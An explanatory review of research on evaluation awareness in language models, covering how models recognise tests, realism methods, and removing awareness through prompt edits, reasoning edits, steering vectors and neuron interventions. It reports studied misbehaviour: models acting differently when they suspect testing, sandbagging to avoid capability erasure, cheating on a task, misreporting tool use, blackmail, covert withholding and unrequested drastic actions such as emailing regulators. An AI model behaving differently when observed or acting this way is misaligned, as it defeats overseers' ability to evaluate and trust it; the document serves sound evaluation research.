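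Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wanted to know whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes signs of a test in the environment, such as implausible tool outputs, from signs in the task itself. The researchers started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up tool outputs for the model under test. What it made up was often unrealistic, so they inspected the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and built a simulation with similar tools and instructions.

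To check the environment separately from the task, they took real Claude Code sessions by their own staff, summarised each task and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the evaluation. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others were right less than half the time. A score reliably below 50% would mean that a model could tell the transcripts apart but mislabelled them. The results suggest that the simulation removed most signs of a test from the environment, at least for these models.

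When the task was sabotage-related research, the models could still tell the simulation from real use, and often cited the high stakes. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, though Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help.

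They also ran scenarios with routine research goals, such as improving a model's performance in mathematics, and the models mentioned testing less often. But these scenarios lack the high stakes that the evaluation was about. A model that helps with mathematics training might still undermine research meant to reduce self-preservation in models like itself.

Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion need not invalidate the test. If real deployment included the same tasks, they would raise the same suspicion there, and the model's behaviour in the test would still be representative. A made-up example shows how strong the suspicion could be. Suppose that tests make up 1% of a model's conversations, and that half of the tests but only one in 1,000 real conversations involve a high-stakes task. The probability that a high-stakes task is a test is then

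0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

A model that knew these rates should be 83% sure it was being tested, even if the simulation were flawless. If one in 20 real conversations were high-stakes, it should be only about 9% sure. So this cue weakens as high-stakes conversations become more common in real use, and no edit to the prompt can weaken it in the same way. Their argument works as long as the model is equally suspicious in both settings. But a model that behaves well when it is 83% sure of a test might behave differently at 9%, so evaluators would have to repeat the test as high-stakes conversations became more common.

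### Asking a model whether a text is a test

The 62% result is reassuring only if the models' answers reflect what they can recognise. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts from evaluations and real use, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. They regard answers to this kind of question as a rough upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

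The question can also make a model more suspicious. Li and colleagues use AUC partly for this reason. If the question raises every transcript's suspicion score equally, the transcripts stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. Using AUC doesn't help if the question mainly raises the scores of ambiguous real conversations.

The exact wording of the question can matter even more. On transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never indicated an evaluation when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about the exchange's origin. Li and colleagues therefore chose the best set of questions separately for each model. An evaluator who asked only about motivation could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't recognized the evaluation.

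Suspicion scores also varied with which model wrote the replies, which accounted for 11.25% of the variation in real conversations. Every judge found conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. In Souly and colleagues' comparison, the real transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts it had produced itself. For models other than Sonnet 4.5, this difference in authorship may have helped them tell real transcripts from simulated ones, or misled them.

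*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the evaluation while answering the original prompt. This is true even if the model answers the later question perfectly. Spontaneous remarks about testing are better evidence, but they give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

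### When realism changes the test

Evaluators can also use the judgement of the model under test to make a test more realistic. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this with Petri in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. The model running the test drafted four versions of each step in a scenario. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts and, after two rounds of revision, picked the version most like real use.

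They then paired the finished transcripts with real ones and asked the model under test which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it should choose the simulated transcript half the time.

| Model | Simulated transcript chosen, ordinary Petri | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

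All four models still recognised most of the tests. The same model chose between the drafts and scored the result, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's particular criteria for realism.

The revised tests also became less focused on their original purpose. This happened most with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms mentioned the test's specific goal in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 criticised drafts for GPT-5.5 instead, the tests stayed closer to their purpose.

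Concerning behaviour rose in three of the models after revision and fell in GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the fall to a change in the scenarios. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, had received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to contact. The realistic versions never combined these three conditions, so the fall doesn't show that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it is less suspicious.

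The increase in Sonnet 4.6 is similarly hard to interpret. In the original tests, the harm was often explicit, and the model refused. The revised tests placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and the model went along with it more often. These revisions made the requests more realistic, but they also changed the requests themselves. To isolate the effect of suspicion, an evaluator would have to keep the request and the opportunity for harm fixed and change only the surrounding details.

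### Starting from real conversations

Williams and colleagues start from real conversations, so they don't have to remove signs of a test from their prompts. They cut off a user's conversation with an earlier OpenAI model after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. They can then measure how often the new model misbehaves before its release and compare that with how often it misbehaves afterwards.

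GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. For traditional evaluations, including tests of scheming and coding benchmarks, the share was between 98.9% and 100%. In most of the real conversations that it misclassified, users were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. So even real use contains some signs of a test, and removing all of them from an evaluation would make it less representative of real use.

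The method predicts some changes in behaviour well. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it correctly in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

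The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real service. The comparison of 5.12% with 5.38% had revealed no such problem, although it involved GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5.4. A simulation can therefore look real to a model and give a badly wrong estimate of the model's behaviour.

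Real conversations provide familiar settings, but they also contain few chances for extreme behaviour. The study could detect new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT only if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of cases, or one in 33,000. A model might sabotage safety research at every opportunity and still not reach that rate if users rarely gave it the chance. Williams and colleagues consider traditional evaluations still crucial for such rare risks.

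### Replacing a surveillance document

A removal test can also check what triggered a suspicious action. In an Alignment Forum post about investigating models' motives, Aditya and Gerson describe a scenario in which Kimi K2.5, an open model, has to improve a company's email asking investors for money. The company's files include a legal review showing that its main client uses the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model warned the investors about this in the email, which Aditya and Gerson call whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance content with mundane content, the rate fell to 0%.

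An off-distribution input is unlikely to explain the drop, because the replacement leaves an ordinary document in an ordinary folder. The drop shows that the surveillance content was necessary for the behaviour in this scenario. It doesn't show that the model acted out of concern for the people under surveillance, because a shocking document in a routine task is also a sign of a test, and a model trying to pass an ethics test would show the same drop.

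Aditya and Gerson checked this by comparing runs in which the model mentioned a possible test with runs in which it didn't, and found that it behaved almost identically in both. This is some evidence that suspicion wasn't the cause, but the model may have been equally suspicious in the other runs without saying so. Other edits are more informative because they leave the surveillance document in place. With these edits, the model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, new investors in 65% and landlords in 11%. If the document had merely signalled an ethics test, one would expect smaller differences between recipients. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was partly trying to protect people with money at stake.

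Their other scenarios show how an edit can mislead. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number and often cheated by reading it from a file. Presenting the task as a casual guessing game instead of a serious assessment lowered the cheating rate from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning showed that it now sometimes took the game for a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Because the edit introduced this new cue, the true effect of presenting the task as an assessment may be larger than the measured 20 points.

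An edit can also fail to change what the evaluator meant to change. DeepSeek R1 sometimes deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading that a score above 50% would lead developers to erase some of its abilities. Its reasoning suggested confusion about what the user wanted. It still underperformed in 34.9% of runs when an added sentence asked for its maximum performance, because it often gave more weight to the warning. More thorough changes to the documents reduced the rate to 6.3%. An evaluator who had tried only the added sentence might have concluded that the model was still underperforming because it wanted to avoid the erasure.

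Strong cues can also hide the effects of weaker ones. In the investor scenario, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered whistleblowing by only 6 points, from 65% to 59%. After Aditya and Gerson had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered it by 16 points, from 19% to 3%. The backup routes in GPT-2 caused the same problem. If an alignment scenario contains several signs of a test, removing any one of them may not change the model's behavior, even if removing all of them would.

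## Removing awareness of a test from a model's reasoning and activations

An evaluator who can't remove every sign of a test from a prompt can try to remove the model's recognition of the test instead. If the model's written reasoning contains a sentence like "The user might be testing me", the evaluator can delete it and let the model continue. An evaluator with access to the activations can also suppress the pattern that seems to represent being tested. Both methods leave the prompt unchanged, so the request and the opportunity for harm stay the same, but either edit can disturb the model in other ways.

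### Cutting and inserting sentences

In May 2026, researchers reported editing the written reasoning of eight open models, including Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-32B. They used four sets of 500 items: harmful requests, scenarios where misbehaving would help the model reach a goal, moral dilemmas and political statements.

Removing awareness meant cutting the reasoning just before the first sentence about being tested and having the model write new continuations until one didn't mention a test. The control cut the reasoning just after that sentence and let the model continue. Adding awareness meant inserting a sentence about being evaluated into reasoning that had none. The control inserted a sentence about the model's own thinking that was unrelated to tests. Because the controls are matched to the interventions, the effects of general disturbance should mostly cancel out.

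The effects were small. The researchers measured them with Cohen's ω, which compares the share of each answer with awareness (p) and without it (q):

ω = √( Σ (p − q)² / q )

If two answers are equally common without awareness, an ω of 0.06 means a shift from 50% to 53%. Inserting a sentence a third of the way through the reasoning had an effect of at most 0.06, averaged over the models. Removing awareness had an effect of at most 0.12, a shift from 50% to 56%. In unedited runs of the same prompts, answers with and without a mention of testing differed by at most 3.7 percentage points.

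The sentence had more effect at the very start of the reasoning. On political statements, it moved answers 11.3 points towards neutrality there, while the same kind of sentence a third of the way through had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that models settle on an answer early and only mention the test afterwards. Some individual effects were larger than the averages and went in different directions. GPT-OSS-120b's political answers moved 26.1 points to the left, while other models' answers moved towards neutrality.

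Other experiments found clearer effects. In work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, Aranguri and Bloom studied Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a collection of harmful requests. Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* reports that sentences about being tested caused the model to refuse more often. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result by Schoen and colleagues (2025) for covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to a task. Covert actions became more common when awareness of the test was removed from the reasoning and less common when it was inserted.

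Kimi K2.5 was also one of the eight models, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The questions probably matter too, because the eight models rarely did anything unsafe, which left little room for an inserted sentence to make them safer. A model that already refuses 97% of harmful requests can gain at most 3 percentage points. FORTRESS leaves more room because its requests are worded like jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. But this doesn't explain why removing awareness had so little effect, since a model that refuses almost everything could still become much less safe.

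The content of the sentence may matter too. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of the 55 FORTRESS requests that produced the most awareness. They then sorted the runs by what the model thought the user was testing.

| What the reasoning mentions | Runs that ended in refusal |
|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's capabilities | 42.6% |
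| A test of both capabilities and safety | 54.1% |
| A test of something unspecified | 77.2% |
| A test of the model's safety | 79.8% |

Part of this pattern comes from the requests, because some produced more suspicion of a safety test than others. Giving each request equal weight narrows the gap between no test and a safety test from 45 to 35 points. In a separate experiment, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences of both kinds into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. Compliance differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse, although their paper is inconsistent about which sentence raised compliance. Either way, an experiment that inserts a few general sentences could average together very different effects.

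### Recognition without the sentence

Cutting a sentence about testing from a model's reasoning may also fail to remove the model's recognition of the test. Zhuang and Aranguri tried comparing continuations from just before and just after such a sentence, as Aranguri and Bloom had done with Kimi K2.5. In 66% of the continuations from before the sentence, Qwen3-32B mentioned the same kind of test again, often in the next sentence. The two sets of continuations were therefore too similar to compare.

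Having the model try again until it doesn't mention a test avoids this problem but can fail on some prompts. If each continuation had a 66% chance of mentioning the test, all 20 attempts would mention it only about once in 4,000 cases. In the study of the eight models, the researchers frequently reached their limit of 20 attempts, so for some prompts nearly every continuation must have mentioned a test. An evaluator who drops those prompts loses the cases where awareness is probably strongest.

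Aranguri measured the tendency behind the sentences more directly by calculating, after each sentence of Kimi K2.5's reasoning, the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" next. He then took the highest probability from each run. Whether the run mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variation in these values, while whether the prompt had led to a mention in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. This suggests that suspicion depends mostly on the prompt, and that whether a particular run mentions it is largely chance. If so, the model is about equally suspicious in runs with and without the sentence. The sentence can still have an effect of its own, because the model reads what it has written.

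Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention the test. They trained models to use type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The gap in type hints between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0 percentage points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Because the researchers trained this habit into the models, the result doesn't show how common it is for such a gap to remain.

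Another trained model outputs a special marker, rather than words, when it recognises a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, telling this model that it was under evaluation made it output the marker much more often on most datasets, while it mentioned being tested in ordinary language about as often as before. The marker is an imperfect measure, because it appeared less often on safety benchmarks, where the original model had most often remarked on the purpose of the test.

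In models without such training, what the model writes can also fail to match its internal signals. For six open models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared a probe's score for each prompt with how clearly the model's output mentioned a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs mentioned no test, so there was little variation for the probe to predict.

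*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned testing when they worked as agents in scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. With so little to cut from such a model's reasoning, an evaluator has to intervene in its activations to find out whether awareness influences it.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The usual method is steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations or subtracts it. To find the direction, researchers write pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". They record the activations *h* for both and average the differences:

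v = average of [ h(evaluation prompt) − h(deployment prompt) ]

To reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested, researchers can replace its activations *h* with *h* − *c*·*v* while it works on the test, where *v* is a vector associated with that awareness and *c* sets the strength of the change. They can also use a feature that a separate network has found in the activations.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic steered the model's activations to reduce its awareness of being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model had become more aware of evaluations during the later stages of its training, and features related to evaluation had become more active. Steering against these features, or along directions derived from pairs that contrasted fictional with real scenarios, made the model mention testing less often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*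 describes a graph from the system card, the report Anthropic published with the model. When researchers suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, mentions of testing fell a lot and misaligned behaviour rose.

That is what one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But a feature for suspicious content might also help a model detect harmful requests. Suppressing it could then cause misbehaviour even if the model recognised the test as readily as before.

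Different steering vectors also gave different results. According to notes on *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026), Anthropic found that without steering, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the tests but mentioned being evaluated more than 80% of the time. One steering vector left misbehaviour at zero, while another raised it to 8%. If the vectors suppressed awareness equally well, awareness alone can't explain the difference. It is hard to tell whether they did, because Anthropic steered only a middle layer and the mentions of testing never disappeared completely.

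### A vector about bookshelves

Anthropic used steering again for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, and a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model has a chance to commit blackmail. Zhuang and Aranguri summarise the result as showing that vectors unrelated to evaluation could match the ones designed to suppress awareness of it.

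An AI-written news report, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes a control vector made from two sentences about a woman putting a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many remarks about being tested. The effect was about as large as that of a vector built from prompts about evaluation and deployment. According to the report, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real changes in behaviour under testing.

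When a control has this much effect, a rise in blackmail is no longer good evidence that suppressing awareness caused it. Awareness could still be the cause, because the shelf vector changed how often GLM-5 mentioned testing and so may have altered blackmail by altering awareness. That would make it a poor control, since a control should leave awareness unchanged. Alternatively, both vectors may have affected blackmail directly and changed the mentions of testing as a side effect.

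Random directions are a more common control, but they have a different weakness. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to make it less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They compared it with 320 random directions, scaled so that each changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vector moved their measure by 4.23, more than any random direction did, but 5% of the random directions moved it by more than about 2.35.

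Activations have thousands of dimensions, so two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the vector has a larger effect than random directions, it does more than disturb the model in general. This doesn't show that the effect comes from the intended concept, because some other meaningful direction might have the same effect.

For a stricter control, Luo and colleagues kept the original pairs of prompts but randomly swapped the two members of some pairs before averaging. Four of these 320 vectors had more effect than the real vector. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with cosines above 0.80, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A control can therefore match the real vector's effect because it is almost the same vector. If every pair gave the same difference *d*, for example, swapping some pairs and averaging would give a multiple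 of *d*, and rescaling it would restore either the original vector or its exact opposite.

The same check would be useful for the shelf vector. If its cosine with the evaluation vector were high, we would expect the two to have similar effects. A cosine near zero would be harder to interpret, because later layers could still turn two perpendicular changes into the same awareness of a test.

### A model whose deployment behaviour is known

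Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model would behave if it didn't recognise the test, so Hua and colleagues made a model whose behaviour they did know. They continued training a Nemotron model on documents which said that it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a certain cue means it is being evaluated. Further training strengthened the habit. If steering works, the model should omit type hints, as it does in deployment, even when the cue is present. Steering did move the model towards its deployment behaviour.

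This is good evidence that steering can work as intended. The vector is unlikely to have suppressed type hints directly, because Hua and colleagues built it from the original model, which had not yet learned the habit, and the 16 pairs of prompts contrasted evaluation with deployment.

This success may not carry over to ordinary models. Type hints in code have little to do with ethics, but a vector about evaluation may well overlap with directions that control refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that even vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness and hallucination, can change how often jailbreaks succeed.

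The trained models also verbalise an unusually large share of their awareness of being tested. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* reports that they verbalise nearly all of it by default, but that substantial unverbalised awareness appears when they have to answer without reasoning. Success in removing their awareness may therefore be weak evidence that the same method would work on a model that recognises a test from many weak signs and doesn't mention it.

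The direction of the effect also varies between models. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering against test awareness made some models safer but made Qwen3 carry out harmful tasks more often. Without knowing how these models behave in deployment, we can't tell which changes brought them closer to that behaviour. For common kinds of misbehaviour, an evaluator could compare the steered model's rate with the rate in real conversations, such as those Williams and colleagues used. This probably wouldn't work for rare kinds like sabotage.

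### Three routes to fewer refusals

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to measure how much of the change in a model's behaviour comes from awareness. They worked mainly with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences about being tested and the rest of the same reasoning, then fixed each one at its average value outside those sentences. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of other neurons in the same layers.

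Across the main experiments, the model mentioned testing in between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs. Holding 5,000 of the selected neurons fixed reduced this to at most 1.4% in each experiment, while doing the same to control neurons had little effect. Scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions did not fall much, so the intervention hadn't broadly damaged the model's abilities. But the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

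The table compares this method with ordinary steering on AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out harmful tasks using tools.

| Intervention | Runs that mention a test | Runs that end in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| Steering away from evaluation | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| Fixing 10,000 neurons | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Refusals fell by about the same amount, although steering hardly reduced mentions of testing. When Feng and colleagues fixed only 1,000 neurons, mentions fell a lot but refusals hardly changed. So the drop in refusals doesn't closely follow the drop in mentions.

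They consider three routes by which fixing the neurons can reduce refusals:

- **The text.** The reasoning no longer mentions a test, and the model bases its answer on the reasoning.
- **Unspoken awareness.** The intervention weakens recognition that the model doesn't put into words.
- **A direct write.** The same neurons also push the activations along a direction that makes the model refuse, whatever it thinks about being tested.

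To check whether changes in the model's text could explain the whole drop in refusals, the researchers looked at questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the control neurons lowered them to 54.5%. These responses had no mention of a test to remove, so the intervention must also lower refusals through at least one of the other routes.

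To isolate the direct write, they added a third condition that fixes the same neurons but leaves the refusal direction alone. Let *o* be a layer's normal output, Δ the change caused by fixing the neurons, and *r* the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The new output is

u = o + Δ − (r·Δ) r

The last term cancels the part of the change along *r*. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and Δ is (−3, −4), the layer's output changes by (0, −4).

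In one AgentHarm task, a user asks the model to post hateful comments about a refugee centre. QwQ-32B normally wrote that this might be a test and then refused. With the neurons fixed, it published the posts in the simulated environment. With the refusal direction preserved, it refused because hate speech is against the guidelines, and it didn't mention a test.

### Dividing the fall in refusals

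For the full calculation, Feng and colleagues ran 440 harmful requests from a benchmark called SorryBench three times under each condition. Let ρ_A be the refusal rate with no intervention, ρ_B the rate with the neurons fixed, and ρ_C the rate with the neurons fixed but the refusal direction preserved. For each of the *n* runs, *a* and *c* are 1 if the model refused under conditions A and C, and 0 if it didn't. Then

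ρ_B − ρ_A = (1/n) Σ_mention (c − a) + (1/n) Σ_no mention (c − a) + (ρ_B − ρ_C)

The first sum covers the runs that mentioned a test under condition A, and the second covers the rest. Together they equal ρ_C − ρ_A, so the three terms always add up to the total change.

Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered refusals from 59.7% to 54.0%. When the refusal direction was preserved, refusals fell only to 57.3%, so the direct write accounts for 3.3 of the 5.7 points. The other 2.4 points are split between runs that mention testing and runs that don't. The table gives each term's share of the total, with 95% intervals in brackets.

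| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Runs with a mention | Runs without a mention | Direct write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The 4–10% is an upper bound on the effect of the text, because the intervention also weakened unspoken awareness in those runs. The 39–47% is an upper bound on the effect of unspoken awareness, because other internal changes may have contributed to it. Only the 48–57% estimates a single route. The first two figures are upper bounds only if the effects mixed into them push in the same direction. If some other internal change made the model refuse more, it could hide part of the effect of awareness.

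The text's share is small because only 108 of the 1,320 runs mentioned a test. With 10,000 neurons fixed, its 4% share amounts to about three fewer refusals among those 108 runs, or 2.8%. The share for the other runs amounts to about 29 fewer refusals among 1,212, or 2.4%, so the effect per run was similar in both groups. The text could account for a much larger share in a test where a model mentions being evaluated 80% of the time, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

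In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the model's reasoning through the first sentence about a test, then fixed the neurons only for the continuation. The model refused in 95.6% of continuations without the intervention, and the intervention lowered that rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. The written sentence may have been enough to cause a refusal, or the model might have refused these requests anyway.

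The direct write's share depends on how well the researchers identified the refusal direction. They took the difference between average activations for refused and accepted prompts, which may miss other directions that lead to refusal. When they used a single direction from one layer throughout, two estimates of the share were 35% and 55%. The share could also have been different if they had removed the direct write before the other effects, since the routes may interact.

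Unspoken awareness was measured with a probe for evaluation, applied to the prompts before any reasoning. Holding 30,000 of the selected neurons fixed lowered the probe's score by 1.98. Holding random neurons fixed lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the apparent loss of awareness could come from altering so many neurons, regardless of which ones.

### Reading the result of a suppression test

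Suppose a model commits blackmail in 2% of test runs, and this rises to 12% after an evaluator suppresses its awareness of being tested. The rise shows that the model can produce this behaviour in the scenario with fairly little interference. The rise is evidence that awareness had been holding the behaviour back only if both mentions and internal signs of awareness fell, and if control vectors of similar strength had less effect. With 19 control vectors, an evaluation vector no different from the rest would still have the largest effect one time in 20 by chance.

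The evaluator can also apply the vector to prompts that offer the same opportunity for blackmail but that the model treats as real, so there is little awareness of a test to suppress. If the vector raises blackmail by 7 points on these prompts, and its other effects are equally strong in both settings, then those effects account for 7 of the original 10 points and suppressing awareness accounts for the other 3. Such prompts are hard to find for extreme behaviour, and the model may be suspicious of them without saying so.

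Even if awareness explains the whole rise, 12% is not an estimate of how often the model would commit blackmail in deployment. The steered activations may be unlike any that occur there, and real users rarely give the model the same opportunity.

If suppressing test awareness doesn't increase misbehaviour, the model may have behaved well for reasons unrelated to the test. The suppression may also have failed, as it can when the model stops mentioning the test but is still aware of it. Or the vector may have reduced awareness but also made the model more cautious, so the two effects cancelled out. According to Smith, some vectors made GLM-5 mention testing less and also made it misbehave less in runs without such mentions. A small number of runs can also miss a rise, since no blackmail in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

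When an unrelated vector also raises blackmail to 12%, the evaluator can't attribute the evaluation vector's rise to suppressed awareness. If the unrelated vector also reduced awareness, that reduction could still explain both results, and the evaluator needs a control that leaves awareness intact. If it didn't, something other than reduced awareness can produce the same rise, and it may also explain the evaluation vector's result.
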